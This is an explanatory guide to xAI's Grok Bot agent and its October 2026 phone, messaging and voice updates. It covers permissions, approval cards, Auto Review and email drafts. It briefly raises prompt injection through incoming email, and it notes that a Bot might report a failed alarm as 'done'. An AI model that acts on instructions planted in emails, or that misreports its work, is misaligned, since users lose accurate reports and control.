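# Grok Bot's October 2026 update: phone apps, messages, voice calls and speed

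## What Grok Bot is and what changed in October 2026

Grok Bot is an AI agent that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built with Cursor, a maker of AI tools for programmers. The beta opened on 11 August 2026 to paying subscribers only. Users give it jobs by text or voice, and it does them on its own computer in the cloud. In October 2026 xAI announced that Grok Bot worked faster and had access to apps on iPhone and Android phones. Users also reported better voice calls and access to X Chat, the private messaging service of the social network X. "The October update" is shorthand for these changes, which did not come in a single release.

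xAI changed its name along the way, so some of its posts appear under SpaceXAI or SpaceXSI. It is the same company throughout.

### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot produces an answer and leaves the user to act on it, for example by copying a draft into an email, filling in a form or making a booking. An agent takes those steps itself. It picks an action, such as opening a web page, checks the result, and repeats this until it has finished or needs a person. An agent can therefore put a mistake directly into a calendar or a customer's inbox, whereas a chatbot's mistake does no harm until somebody acts on it.

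SpaceXAI advertises Grok Bot as doing work "in the actual tool instead of a chat draft" (*Grok Bot is now included with more plans*, 2026). In the launch post, *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), a SpaceXAI sales employee praises a Bot for doing a job "without me verifying and reviewing". New users should probably still review a Bot's work, because the employee is advertising their employer's product and the post gives no figures on how often unreviewed work was wrong.

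xAI calls each agent in the product a Bot. One user can run several, each with its own chat, memory and recurring jobs, and the Bots can message each other and pass work along.

### The cloud computer

All of a user's Bots work on one remote machine with a browser, a command line and file storage. The rules below follow the fullest account of this machine, xAI's documentation page *Use the computer and apps*, as last updated on 12 November 2026. Bots keep working when the user closes the laptop or the app. Files and browser sign-ins carry over between tasks, so a Bot usually doesn't have to log in again. The user can open a preview at any time to watch the clicks and typing.

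Each Bot has its own screen, so several can work at once, but each can run only one on-screen task at a time. Despite the separate screens, all Bots on an account share files, command-line credentials and login sessions. If the user signs in to a shop for one Bot, the others can use that session too. xAI advises keeping a credential off the machine if any of the user's Bots should not have it. Separation between users is much stricter, as each user gets a dedicated computer with hardware isolation.

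xAI has not always described this consistently. According to xAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026), a post of 3 September, each Bot runs on its own computer. But the launch announcement on Cursor's forum, Cursor's *Introducing Grok Bot*, agrees with the November documentation that the Bots share one, and anyone deciding what to sign in to should assume sharing.

### Connected apps, computer use and phone app access

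A Bot can reach the user's software by different routes, and much of the confusion about October comes from mixing them up.

A connected app is a structured link to an online service. The user signs in with the service once, and the service issues a token, a digital key that lets software act in the account without the password. Cursor's servers hold the token, and the Bot can send requests through the link but never receives the token itself. With Gmail connected, a Bot can search, read, write and send mail, and apply labels. A Bot can do only what the user's account can already do, and sometimes less. For example, the Google Calendar link lets it create events but not change the settings of a Google Meet call.

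Computer use means operating software as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. It lets Grok Bot use the many websites it can't connect to directly. xAI recommends using a connected app where one exists, because it is more reliable than clicking through a site.

The October update added phone app access, which lets a Bot use functions on the user's phone, such as Reminders or Contacts, through the Grok Bot mobile app. The user must allow each function first.

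A Bot could add a dentist's appointment to Google Calendar through the connected app, on the calendar's website in the cloud browser, or through the phone's Calendar app if that app shows the same account. Blocking one of these routes doesn't block the others. For example, xAI warns team administrators that a Bot can still use a service's website after they block its connected app.

A Bot can run commands on the user's own Mac or Windows computer only if the user enables this, and by default it must ask before each command.

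### One invoice from start to finish

SpaceXAI says its own staff hand jobs over to Grok Bot, including processing invoices that arrive in Gmail. The launch post doesn't give the steps, but the November documentation has enough detail to work out how such a job would run.

Suppose the owner of a small firm has a bill from a printing company in Gmail and asks a Bot to enter it in the firm's accounts and check with the owner before paying. The Bot looks for the message through the Gmail connection. If the owner hasn't connected Gmail, a card in the chat offers to connect it and leads to Google's sign-in page, where the product appears as "Grok", not "Cursor". On a company account, Google may require the firm's administrator to approve Grok before the Bot can continue, and trying another browser won't change that.

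Once it has the amount and due date, the Bot opens the accounting service through a connected app, or through the website if there isn't one. To log in, it first tries a login the owner has saved in Vault, Grok Bot's store for login details, and then a connected password manager such as 1Password. If neither works, it asks the owner to fill in a secure form. In each case, the software enters the password without showing it to the Bot. Some checks still need a person, including passkeys and any CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out automated visitors) that the Bot can't get past. For these, the owner takes over the cloud computer, completes the check, and tells the Bot to continue.

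While the Bot works, a separate AI check called Auto Review can let a proposed action run, have the Bot ask first, or block it. When the Bot has to ask, an approval card appears in the chat, showing the action with options to allow or deny it. The Bot can pay with a card from Vault or a connected wallet, but if the bank requires card verification, the owner has to complete it. The Bot ends the job by sending a result or a question in the same chat.

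So that the owner doesn't have to ask every time, a Bot can follow along while a person does a job once and save the steps as a routine, which runs on a schedule or in response to an event. Users can also claim an email address for their Bots and give suppliers a variant of it just for invoices. The Bot doesn't act on new mail there unless the owner sets up a routine that watches for it. Anyone can write to the address, so xAI advises limiting such a routine to known senders. Any reply the routine writes stays a draft until the owner presses Send.

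### Who makes it, and what else is called Grok

xAI joined SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, on 2 February 2026, according to the company's dated list of news posts, published by SpaceXSI (2026). By July the press was calling the AI business SpaceXAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) used that name on 8 July and reported that the company had acquired Cursor. The merger evidently took a while to complete: on the day of the launch Hall (2026), in *Grok Bot is an all-new iPhone and Mac app*, described the two firms as still in the process of becoming one.

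The name SpaceXSI is harder to date. By mid-October it appeared in the news list even for events in May, so the company seems to have changed older entries. The previous name lasted longer outside the company. Parvez (2026) still used it on 8 November in *SpaceXAI Grok Bot availability just keeps growing*, an article about the "jumble" of subscription plans. The web address is still x.ai.

Cursor is credited on the launch post, and it also stores the keys to connected apps on its servers. Its team settings control which apps an employee's Bot may use, and users can report bugs on its forum. People who install the Android app sign in with a Cursor account. Despite Cursor's involvement, users do not have to write code.

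Grok Bot is separate from Grok, the chatbot that xAI announced in November 2023. In Apple's App Store, SpaceXSI presents Grok as an assistant for asking anything, doing research and making images. The two products have become more alike because the chatbot gained links to outside apps in May 2026 and, in July, jobs that run on a schedule or when an email arrives. Grok Bot differs in having a lasting computer and a team of Bots that work on it. The setup in Tesla's cars also treats Grok Bot as a separate feature from standard Grok, according to EconoTimes' *Grok Bot Extends Mobile App Access to iOS and Android Users* (2026). Instructions for one product may therefore not work in the other, and a review of "Grok" may not be about Grok Bot.

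### The releases by date

- 11 August: xAI opened the beta on desktop computers and iPhones, for subscribers to three of its own and Cursor's plans.
- 29 August: xAI released a closer link to X. Users who connected their X accounts could have a Bot search posts, read their timeline and check mentions, according to TechDevNotes (2026), which tracks changes to xAI's website.
- Early September: the Android app followed. Cursor's *Grok Bot is Now Live on Android* promised the same Bots and conversations on every device.
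- 28 September: xAI launched shared Bots for groups of colleagues. Each person's conversations with the Bot stay private, according to SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026).
- 30 September: Musk reposted a video by Matt Palmer on what was new in Grok Bot. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot adds team workspaces, Plaid finance tools, and voice calls* (2026) reproduces the list, which also included a link to bank accounts.
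- 16 October: xAI announced changes to speed and design.
- 19 October: Blake (2026), in *Grok Bot Now Works With the iPhone Action Button*, explained how to start Grok Bot from the programmable button on the side of newer iPhones.
- 22 October: phone app access began to reach iPhone and Android users.
- 2 November: xAI launched version 1.0.

Voice calls therefore came before October. The September video already showed a Bot searching the user's chats during a call and handling interruptions, so the October update can at most have improved calls. xAI released a new speech model, Grok Voice 3.0, on 14 October, but the entry in its news list doesn't mention Grok Bot, so saying that the model improved the Bot's calls would be a guess.

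### What xAI announced and what users listed

The company issued statements about the changes of 16 and 22 October. The second, posted on Grok Bot's official X account, named Calendar, Reminders, Contacts and "more apps". *Grok Bot Can Now Use Your iPhone's Apps, but Not iMessage Yet* (Blake, 2026) reported the next day that the accompanying graphic added Messages, Location and Home. *Grok Bot can now add events, set reminders* (Agarwal, 2026) covered the same release.

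The claims about better voice calls and access to X Chat first appeared in lists that users posted. The X Chat claim has somewhat more support because the news site iPhone in Canada also reported it. Blake refers to the site's own 17 October report on a "major" update with X Chat support. That report doesn't establish which messages a Bot can read or whether it can send any.

The two kinds of claim differ on alarms, for example. Some users reported setting them by voice, but the official graphic doesn't include alarms, and one tester found that they didn't work. Both accounts could be true, because xAI was releasing the phone functions gradually, and two people with the same model of phone could have had different versions of Grok Bot on the same day. Blake's account of what people were doing with the new access is also second-hand, since it comes from a summary of posts on X.

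Some unofficial information proved correct, though. On 20 October, Kevin Logan shared text from an early build that suggested Grok Bot would gain access to Mail and Notes on the Mac. The October release included neither, and Blake rightly treated the leak as a rumor. On 12 November, Quintet (2026) reported in *Grok Bot Can Now Read and Send Messages on Your Mac* that it could access both, along with Messages.

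The Grok Bot app had been available on iPhones since August, although EconoTimes presented the October release as the bot's arrival on phones, following its arrival in Tesla's cars.

Sources disagree about when Grok Bot 1.0 launched. SpaceXSI's official post, *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026), is dated 2 November, but *Grok Bot大升级，AI同事开始抢活干*, a 12 November article on the Chinese business site TMTPost, says the launch took place in the early hours of 12 November. The company's own date is the better guide, though the ten-day gap remains unexplained. On either date, the October functions reached people while Grok Bot was still in beta. In the official post, xAI describes Bots as "faster and more reliable" in the browser than during the beta, so someone who tries the product now can't tell how much of its speed dates from October.

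The apps also have their own version numbers. By 2 December the iPhone app had reached version 1.29.0, which added a Home Screen widget, according to *Grok Bot Gets an iPhone Widget* (Blake, 2026). If a function described in a guide is missing from the phone, the app's version number is the first thing to check.

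## Letting Grok Bot use the apps on a phone

Phone app access, which xAI announced on 22 October, takes a few taps to set up, but it has limits that the announcement didn't mention. A Bot can look up a contact but can't add one, it can't move a repeating meeting, and it can't reach the phone while the Grok Bot app is closed.

The rules below follow xAI's *Grok Bot for Mobile*, as last updated on 11 November 2026, except where another source appears by name.

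### What the phone and the account need

An iPhone needs iOS 18 or later, and an Android phone needs Android 9 or later. The iPhone app also runs on iPads with iPadOS 18. Alarms and timers need a newer version of iOS than the rest of the app, but xAI doesn't name the version. If an iPhone's iOS version is too old for them, Alarms doesn't appear in the list of apps.

The user also needs a paid plan that includes Grok Bot. For new customers, this means Premium, Super or Ultra on The X Subscription. Older paid Cursor plans for individuals also count, as do several Grok and X subscriptions once the user links them. Anyone who already has one of these should sign in with the existing account and ignore the app's offer to sell a plan. Users who want to undo a link or move it to another account have to ask the support team, according to xAI's *Frequently asked questions*, updated on 12 November.

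Bots belong to an account, so the phone must use the same login as the desktop app. This is easy to get wrong on an iPhone, where the sign-in screen offers Google, Apple and email, and may also suggest an account from the X or Grok app. If the usual Bots don't appear, the phone may be using a different login.

According to xAI's *Troubleshooting*, updated on 19 November, Grok Bot requires an update once the installed version is more than 14 days old and a newer one is available. Someone who tries phone app access today is therefore using a different version from the one people tested in October.

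### Giving permission

A user can allow apps ahead of time:

1. Open Grok Bot on the phone, go to Settings and choose Connect apps.
2. Next to All, choose iPhone, iPad or Android. The phone's own apps appear under This iPhone, This iPad or This device.
3. Choose Allow beside an app, then accept the permission request that the phone itself shows.
4. Check that the label now reads Allowed.

Allow means that Grok Bot doesn't have permission yet, and Allowed means that it does. Denied means that the user has turned down the request. The button then changes to Open Settings, which leads to the phone's own settings, where the user has to turn on the permission. Alarms on Android needs no permission, so its entry just describes what it does.

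The Connect apps screen also lists online services such as Gmail, which have different labels. Added means the service is installed, but the user may not have signed in. Connected means the sign-in worked. Google Calendar can therefore be Connected while the phone's Calendar is Denied, so whether a Bot succeeds depends on which one it tries.

Users can also skip these steps and wait until a Bot needs an app. The first time it does, a card appears in the chat with the words "Grok Bot needs permission" and the names of the app and the phone. The user has to answer on that phone, because the card on other devices only shows where to go. The Bot waits up to five minutes for an answer. If the user allows the app after that but within an hour, the Bot can resume the request without being asked again.

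While someone is using the desktop app on a Mac or Windows computer, Grok Bot sends its notifications there and not to the phone, so they may not notice the card within five minutes. Allowing the apps in advance is safer than relying on noticing the card.

Permission to use an app also covers later requests. Whether the Bot still asks before each use depends on Auto Review and any limit a company's administrator has set. If Auto Review is off and there is no such limit, the Bot uses the phone's apps without asking, so it makes sense to allow only the apps that a planned job needs.

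The phone's settings can narrow the access further. If the user shares only some contacts with Grok Bot, it sees only those. The settings also affect how precise a location it receives.

The Android app could read the phone's notifications until version 1.18.0 removed this function. Early users who granted that access may still have the permission turned on. They can withdraw it in the phone's settings, under Notifications and then Device & app notifications.

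### What a Bot can do in each app

| App | Phones | Read | Add | Change | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | iPhone, Android | Events | Yes | Yes, except repeating events | Yes, except repeating events |
| Contacts | iPhone, Android | Phone numbers, emails, addresses, birthdays | No | No | No |
| Location | iPhone, Android | Current position | No | No | No |
| Alarms | iPhone, Android | On iPhone, those Grok Bot set | Alarms and timers, up to 24 hours ahead | No | On iPhone, those Grok Bot set |
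| Reminders | iPhone only | Reminders | Yes | Yes, including checking off | Yes |
| Home | iPhone only | State of accessories | No | Yes, such as lights, blinds, thermostats and locks | No |

The rule on repeating events excludes many ordinary requests, because weekly meetings and classes are the events people most often need to move. xAI doesn't say whether a Bot can create a repeating event on the phone. A Bot never invites anyone to an event it adds through the phone, so if it puts "Lunch with Sam" in the calendar, the user still has to tell Sam.

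The restriction on contacts conflicts with what xAI advertised. Blake reported that the graphic in the October announcement described the Contacts permission as "Find and add contacts". By 11 November, the documentation described read-only access. xAI may have narrowed the function after the launch, or the graphic may have been wrong from the start. Either way, users should enter new phone numbers by hand.

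The label for Location is "Find places near you", but the Bot receives the phone's position without an address or place name. To suggest a nearby café, it has to look up that position elsewhere, such as on a map website. If the phone shares only an approximate location, the suggestions may be some distance off.

An alarm rings once, the next time the phone's clock shows the chosen time. It has no date, so a Bot can't set one more than 24 hours ahead. Timers have the same limit. The Bot can't change an alarm, but on an iPhone it can cancel one it set and make another. On Android it passes the request to the phone's Clock app, which may open on the screen. The Clock app doesn't confirm that it saved the alarm, so the Bot asks the user to check. If the alarm is for a flight or an exam, the user should check it on an iPhone too.

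Reminders and Home are available on iPhones but not on Android phones. The October post named Reminders without mentioning this limit, and Blake's report wrongly listed both functions for iOS and Android. Home covers door locks, garage doors and security systems as well as lights, and the same approval rules apply to all of them.

New reminders go into the iPhone's default list, and new events go into its default calendar, unless the user names another.

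The table is already missing Apple Health. *Grok Bot Adds Apple Health Support on iPhone* (Quintet, 2026) reported on 4 December that Grok Bot could answer questions about steps, sleep and workouts if the user connects Apple Health.

### Why the Grok Bot app has to stay open

Bots work in the cloud but still need an open app on the phone, probably because the phone controls access to its calendar, contacts and alarms. Apps that the user has approved can use them, but a computer elsewhere can't open them directly.

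xAI hasn't published the technical design, but its rules fit a simple relay. The Bot sends a request to the Grok Bot app, the app reads the calendar or sets the alarm, and the answer goes back to the cloud. Apple's own system for calendars works along these lines. According to Nylas, which offers a calendar service for software developers, it runs inside an app on the device, after the user grants permission there.

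The Grok Bot app counts as closed when it is in the background. If the user has switched to a game or locked the phone, the Bot can't use the phone's apps. It asks the user to open Grok Bot and try again.

This affects some of the quickest ways to send a request. Without opening the app, people can dictate a message to a Bot using a shortcut on an iPhone, or send it a link or photo from the share menu on either system. The Bot can start work in the cloud when the message arrives, but it can't finish a request like "put this concert in my phone's calendar" until the app is open.

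Phone app access works only inside the Grok Bot app, in the user's own chat with a Bot they own. It doesn't work in group chats, in Slack, or with a colleague's Team Bot.

Routines are a poor match for phone app access because they run in the cloud at a set time, whether or not the phone is on. For a routine to summarize the day's appointments from the phone's Calendar at 7 a.m., Grok Bot would at least have to be open on the phone at that time. Even that may not be enough, because xAI describes phone app access as something a Bot does when the user asks, and doesn't say whether a routine counts as a request. If the appointments are in a connected Google Calendar, the routine can summarize them without the phone.

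Routines that use connected apps can still stall if they need approval. An approval request in a live chat waits for the user, but one from a routine expires after about 30 minutes, and the action doesn't run. For example, someone who wakes at 8 a.m. could miss a request from a 7 a.m. routine. xAI advises turning on notifications for Bots that run routines.

### The phone's Calendar or a connected Google Calendar

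The phone's calendar and the Google connection give the Bot different access, though they can look the same because many people see their Google events in the phone's Calendar app. On Apple devices, an app with calendar permission can reach all the calendars synced to the device, according to Nylas. These might include a family calendar in iCloud, Apple's online storage service, and calendars from a work account and a Google account. The Google connection covers the Google account the user signed in to, but the Bot can use it at any hour and from any device.

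The phone's Calendar suits quick requests made with the phone in hand, especially if the user's events are in iCloud or spread over several accounts. The connected Google Calendar is better for routines and for requests from a computer or a group chat. It may also be worth trying for repeating events, since xAI states that restriction only for phone app access. A test event would show whether it works before a Bot moves a real meeting.

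Using both routes can cause double bookings. Suppose the phone's default calendar is in iCloud and the user asks a Bot to add a dentist's appointment through the phone. The appointment goes into iCloud, so a routine that looks for free time in Google Calendar finds the hour empty and offers it to a customer. xAI's page on phones gives no rule for which route a Bot takes when both are available, so the request should name the calendar, as in "add it to my Google work calendar".

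The routes also fail for different reasons. Phone access fails when the app isn't open or the phone has denied permission. The Google connection fails when Google ends the Bot's access, which according to *Troubleshooting* usually follows a password change, a security alert, an administrator's rule, or the use of a VPN or a shared account. To restore the Google connection, the user has to check Google's security page and reconnect, since reopening the phone app doesn't help.

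### A request that works and one that fails

The documented rules are detailed enough to trace how a Bot would handle a request. Suppose that at 3 p.m. on a Tuesday, an iPhone owner wants to call an accountant, Priya Shah, the next morning. With Grok Bot open, the owner asks a Bot to find a free hour that morning, look up Priya's number, add the call to the phone's calendar and set an alarm for ten minutes before it.

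The Bot first reads Wednesday's events. If this is its first use of Calendar, the permission card appears and the owner chooses Allow. The owner has appointments from 9 to 10 a.m. and from 11:30 a.m., so the Bot picks 10 a.m. It then looks up Priya in Contacts, which may bring up a second card. If the owner has shared only a few contacts and Priya isn't one of them, the search finds nothing, even though the number is on the phone.

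Next, the Bot adds the call to the default calendar. Priya receives no invitation, so the owner still has to arrange the time with her. Finally, the Bot sets an alarm for 9:50 a.m. The next 9:50 a.m. is on Wednesday, so the alarm rings on the right day.

If the call had been in the afternoon, the alarm could have rung on the wrong day. For a 4 p.m. call on Wednesday, the alarm would have to ring at 3:50 p.m. that day, 24 hours and 50 minutes after the request. An alarm set for 3:50 p.m. would ring on Tuesday instead, 50 minutes after the request. The owner could avoid this by asking for the alarm after 3:50 p.m. on Tuesday.

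Suppose Priya can't do Wednesday, and on Tuesday the owner asks for the same arrangement on Friday. The Bot can still check the calendar, find the number and add the event, because none of these has a 24-hour limit. Only the alarm fails, because if the Bot sets it that day for 9:50 a.m., it will ring on Wednesday, two days early. A timer can't replace it, because Friday morning is almost 67 hours away.

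xAI doesn't describe how a Bot responds to such a request. It should refuse the alarm and explain why, but the owner shouldn't take a cheerful "done" on trust. On an iPhone, the owner can ask the Bot to list the alarms it has set.

To get around the limit, the owner could ask again on Thursday after 9:50 a.m. On an iPhone, a reminder for Friday morning may also work, though the owner should check that the Bot saved the time as well as the text. On either system, a routine could send a message at 9:50 a.m. on Friday, even with the app closed, but the message arrives as an ordinary notification, which is easier to miss or sleep through than an alarm.

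### Early reports of faults

According to Blake, the Bot also told the October tester who couldn't set alarms that their iPhone wasn't connected, and the tester called the experience "flaky".

The rules in the November documentation could explain both problems. The app may have been in the background, which would have kept the Bot from reaching the phone at all. The iPhone's iOS version may have been too old for alarms, or the tester may have asked for an alarm more than 24 hours ahead. Because the release was gradual, alarms also may not have reached this tester yet.

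It could equally have been a bug. The cause isn't known, because Blake doesn't give the phone's iOS version or the wording of the request, and the documentation dates from almost three weeks later. One complaint also isn't enough to tell how often phone app access failed in October, let alone how often it fails now.

*Troubleshooting* suggests that anyone who has the same problem today keep Grok Bot open on the phone, ask from their own chat with their own Bot, and look for a Denied label under Connect apps. If that doesn't help, the Manage your devices page, under Settings > Bot, shows which phones and computers are online and whether a company's administrator has blocked Bots from using the phone's apps.

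If Grok Bot is open on two phones, it uses the one that sent the message when it can. Otherwise it gives priority to a phone that already has the necessary permission. An alarm requested from a desktop computer could therefore ring on the wrong phone.

xAI says that fully closing and reopening the app clears most problems, and Cursor's public status page shows whether Grok Bot itself is down. Resetting the cloud computer is a bad idea here. It doesn't change the phone's permissions, and it can lose very recent work.

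### How Claude and ChatGPT compare

Other assistants can reach some of the same information. Anthropic's Claude works with apps on the phone, much as Grok Bot does, while ChatGPT's new links to Apple's calendar and email work through iCloud. Hall (2026), in *iCloud Mail and Calendar plugins now work with ChatGPT*, reported their release on 27 October, five days after xAI's announcement.

The table compares what each company or reviewer lists. The Claude column follows two undated Anthropic help pages, *Use Claude with iOS apps* and *Use Claude with Android apps*. The ChatGPT column covers only the two iCloud plugins, which *OpenAI Adds iCloud Calendar and Mail Plugins and Dot Texting* (Voorhees, 2026) describes based on OpenAI's text in the app.

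| | Grok Bot on the phone | Claude on the phone | ChatGPT's iCloud plugins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Read, add, change, delete; no changes to repeating events | Read, create, change; can create repeating events | Find, create, change |
| Contacts | Look up | No access | Look up in iCloud |
| Alarms | iPhone and Android, within 24 hours | Android only | No |
| Reminders | iPhone only | iPhone only | No |
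| Apple Home | iPhone only | Not listed | No |
| Location | Yes | Yes, except on Team and Enterprise plans | No |
| Email | Through a connected app, not the phone | Drafts that the user sends | Read, manage, send |

On an iPhone, Grok Bot has access to more of the phone itself than the other two do. Claude has no access to contacts, so it could not complete the second step of the request about Priya Shah unless the owner supplied the number. However, Anthropic gives a weekly team meeting as an example of an event Claude can create. On its Android page, Anthropic also tells users to specify the days on which an alarm should repeat, whereas a Grok Bot alarm rings only once.

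ChatGPT's plugins also work on the web and in the desktop app, so they don't need the phone app to be open. This makes them the closest equivalent to Grok Bot's Google Calendar connection for people who keep their events with Apple. Voorhees had been using Google Calendar more for several months, mainly because OpenAI's agents were hard to get working with iCloud. The plugins don't cover everything in the phone's Calendar app, because some accounts, such as a Microsoft work account, aren't part of iCloud.

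ChatGPT takes more effort to set up. Each plugin needs an app-specific password, a separate password that lets one program into an Apple account. Apple's *Access your iCloud Mail, Calendar, and Contacts in third-party apps* describes these passwords as the fallback for apps that don't support Apple's simpler method, in which the user just chooses Allow.

The assistants differ most in how they ask for confirmation. When Claude needs a permission, the user can choose Allow once, Always allow or Don't allow. Grok Bot's permission card has only a lasting Allow. Its approval card for phone apps offers Allow once, but xAI guarantees that this card will appear before every use only where a company's administrator requires it. On a personal account, Auto Review determines whether Grok Bot asks first. Claude is also stricter about messages and emails. It fills in the text, and the user presses Send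 in the messaging or email app.

According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, users may be able to let ChatGPT read from a connected app freely but have it ask before making any change, which would be useful for calendars. Another setting makes it ask before reading as well. The choices vary by account and app. If a task triggered by an event needs approval, OpenAI says that the task pauses until the user reviews the action, whereas an approval request from a Grok Bot routine expires after about half an hour.

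## Giving Grok Bot access to messages and talking to it by voice

A Bot can handle some of the user's messages, but each service has its own rules. The main gap is phone texts, which a Bot can't read or send through an iPhone or Android phone, despite what xAI advertised in October.

The table is based on xAI's *Message and collaborate*, last updated on 12 November 2026, and the company's November pages on phones and connected apps. The Mac row is based on a 12 November announcement.

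| Channel | A Bot can read | A Bot can send | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| X Chat | What the user writes to it | Replies to the user | Linked X, Grok and Cursor accounts |
| Direct messages on X | The user's messages | Not stated | X plugin |
| Public posts on X | Posts, mentions and trends | Nothing | None |
| Texts on a phone | Nothing | Nothing | Not available |
| Messages on a Mac | Messages | Messages | Allow button in the Mac app |
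| Gmail or Outlook | The connected mailbox | Drafts by default | Connect apps |
| The Bots' own email address | Mail sent to that address | Emails, some only as drafts | Claim an address |

### Talking to a Bot in X Chat

Users reported in October that Grok Bot had access to X Chat. The function that xAI documents lets users write to their own Bots in X Chat, either in the X app or on X's website. These are the same Bots as in the Grok Bot app. xAI doesn't describe any way for a Bot to read the user's X Chat conversations with other people or to write to those people.

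X Chat support was still reaching users gradually on 12 November, so even someone with the right plan and the latest X app may not have it. Users must also link their Grok and Cursor accounts, which they can do from X Chat only with a personal account. Those whose company manages their email domain, or whose Cursor account belongs to a team, have to use the Grok Bot app instead. An older Cursor setting, Privacy Mode (Legacy), also blocks X Chat until the user switches to the current Privacy Mode.

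Some people will find an unfamiliar new Bot in X Chat, or see "Something went wrong" when they tap their own. Their X account is probably linked to a different Grok account from the one they use with Grok Bot. Trying again doesn't help. They need to sign in to the right Grok account and to X in the same browser, link the two on the page given in xAI's instructions, and restart the X app. Linking fails if the Grok account is already linked to another X account.

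### Whether encryption keeps messages from the company

X Chat uses end-to-end encryption between people, so only the devices in the conversation can decrypt the messages, and the company that carries them can't read them. But a Bot works in the cloud and needs readable text to answer a question or carry out a job, so encryption almost certainly doesn't keep a message from the company once the user sends it to a Bot.

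xAI's instructions for using Bots in X Chat don't mention encryption, so this conclusion rests on how the product works and on an earlier case. In December 2025, X brought the Grok chatbot into X Chat. IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Comes to X Chat* reported Musk's confirmation that messages sent to Grok were unencrypted. X had not said how long it kept them or whether it used them to train AI models. Grok Bot is a separate product, but it has the same need for readable text.

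A company can build servers that process messages without letting its own staff see them. xAI does not promise this in its X Chat instructions.

The same applies to messages from other people. If a user pastes a friend's message from an encrypted chat into a conversation with a Bot, the company can receive a readable copy. The friend may still believe that only two people have seen it.

### Direct messages and public posts on X

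To let a Bot read direct messages on X, the user adds the X plugin under Connect apps and signs in with X. The plugin also gives access to bookmarks, the home timeline and the list of people who liked the user's posts. All of the user's Bots can then use the connection.

The plugin needs X API credits, which pay for requests that software makes to X. According to TechDevNotes, the August release set up a developer account for users who lacked one and gave paying Grok Bot users some free starting credits. Someone who has a Bot check their messages every few minutes could presumably use up the free credits and have to buy more.

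xAI doesn't say whether the plugin can send direct messages, or whether it reaches encrypted X Chat conversations. If the encryption works as intended, X's servers shouldn't be able to hand over readable copies of those. A user can test this by asking a Bot for the latest message in an encrypted chat and in an ordinary one.

Without a connection, a Bot can search public posts, open one from a link, read an account's posts and mentions, see who quoted or reposted a post, and count recent posts on a topic. This access is read-only, and the Bot doesn't sign in as the user.

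Tagging @bot in a public X post addresses Grok Bot's official account, which sometimes answers questions about the product. When people asked it for help with the Mac apps in November, it directed them back to their own Bots, Quintet reported. xAI's November instructions don't list a public tag as a way to start a job, so users can't count on one reaching their own Bots. Anyone can also read a request made this way. Inside the Grok Bot app, typing @ selects a Bot, group, routine or app.

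### What happened to text messages

The graphic in the 22 October announcement showed a Messages button with the description "Read and send messages", so Agarwal listed Messages among the phone apps that Grok Bot could use. But Blake reported that when a user asked about iMessage, Apple's messaging service, the official account replied that it was "not part of this update".

That reply didn't make clear whether Messages worked on Android, or for ordinary texts on an iPhone. By 11 November, xAI had listed every phone app a Bot could use. Messages wasn't among them, so it didn't work on either system.

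xAI hasn't said what the button was for. One explanation is that it referred to the Android app's former ability to read notifications, which often show the sender and opening words of a text. A Bot with this access could have seen parts of incoming messages from many apps. It would also fit Blake's second-hand report that people were using the update to read their messages. However, xAI never connected the two functions, and reading notifications wouldn't explain the promise to send messages.

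The graphic may also have shown a function that xAI had planned for the Mac. According to Quintet, the graphic for the Mac release on 12 November had similar buttons, including one for reading and sending in Messages. Several other descriptions, such as "Find and add contacts", matched those in the October graphic. The leaked text of 20 October also mentioned Mac and iPhone apps together.

This second explanation seems more likely, since it accounts for both reading and sending. It would mean that xAI advertised Messages on phones by mistake or too early, and had nothing to withdraw. The only feature xAI has documented removing is notification reading on Android, and it gives no reason.

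A Mac is therefore the best option for someone who wants a Bot to handle texts. Each app on the Mac has its own Allow button, so the user can allow Messages without allowing Mail or Notes. According to Quintet, the announcement doesn't name a minimum version of macOS. It also doesn't lift the limit on iPhones.

It is safer to try the Mac function on an unimportant conversation first, because the October graphic was wrong about texts on the iPhone and the November graphic mistakenly repeated the description of Location under Calendar.

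### Which emails go out and which wait

For email, a Bot can use the user's Gmail or Outlook account, or a separate address that the user claims for all their Bots. The rules for sending email differ between the two options.

| Sending account | The user asks in chat | A routine writes the email |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail or Outlook, normal setting | Waits as a draft | Waits as a draft |
| Gmail or Outlook, drafts disabled | Goes out if Auto Review allows it | Probably goes out if Auto Review allows it |
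| The Bots' own address | Goes out if Auto Review allows it | Always waits as a draft |

With the normal setting, a Gmail or Outlook message appears in the chat as a card marked "Needs approval". The user can edit the recipients and text, then choose Send or Discard. The card also lists any files the Bot has attached. If one of them has changed since the Bot prepared the draft, the message is not sent and the card reopens for another check.

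The user can disable drafts for that Bot from the menu on this card. The Bot then sends messages directly, subject to Auto Review. The user can undo this by choosing "Needs approval" on a draft card or by asking the Bot.

It is safer to disable drafts only for a Bot that doesn't run routines. xAI guarantees that a routine's email will wait for the user if it comes from the Bots' own address, but gives no such guarantee for Gmail or Outlook. A routine might therefore send mail from those accounts in the user's name while they are asleep.

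Suppose a shop owner tells a Bot to email a supplier about a late delivery. If the Bot uses Gmail with the normal setting, the owner sees the wording before it is sent. If it uses its own address, the message may go out at once, because xAI treats the request in chat as permission to send. When either account would work, the Bot asks which one to use. Owners who want to check the text every time can ask for a draft and tell the Bot not to send it.

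xAI's descriptions of this case don't fit together perfectly. *Message and collaborate* says that Bots draft outgoing messages by default, without exempting their own address. The more specific rule, that a requested email goes out once Auto Review allows it, is probably the one that applies.

To connect Gmail, the user adds it under Connect apps and finishes signing in with Google within about ten minutes. The user can connect only one Gmail mailbox at a time. To claim a separate email address, the user can ask a Bot or choose Email under Connect apps. Each user gets only one such address and can't rename or delete it.

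The Bots' address also has no ordinary inbox, so the user has to ask a Bot what has arrived, and mail from the last minute may not show up yet. If a message fails the spam or virus scan, the Bot can't read its text or attachments. An email can have up to 50 recipients, but a first message to someone new goes to one person at a time and includes an unsubscribe link. On company teams, the feature is off until an administrator turns it on.

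xAI says that Bots treat emails from other people as information and not as instructions. How well this works is a question about prompt injection, which a later section covers.

### Dictation, voice memos and live calls

Grok Bot has separate functions for dictation, voice memos and live conversation, and a complaint about "voice" could refer to any of them.

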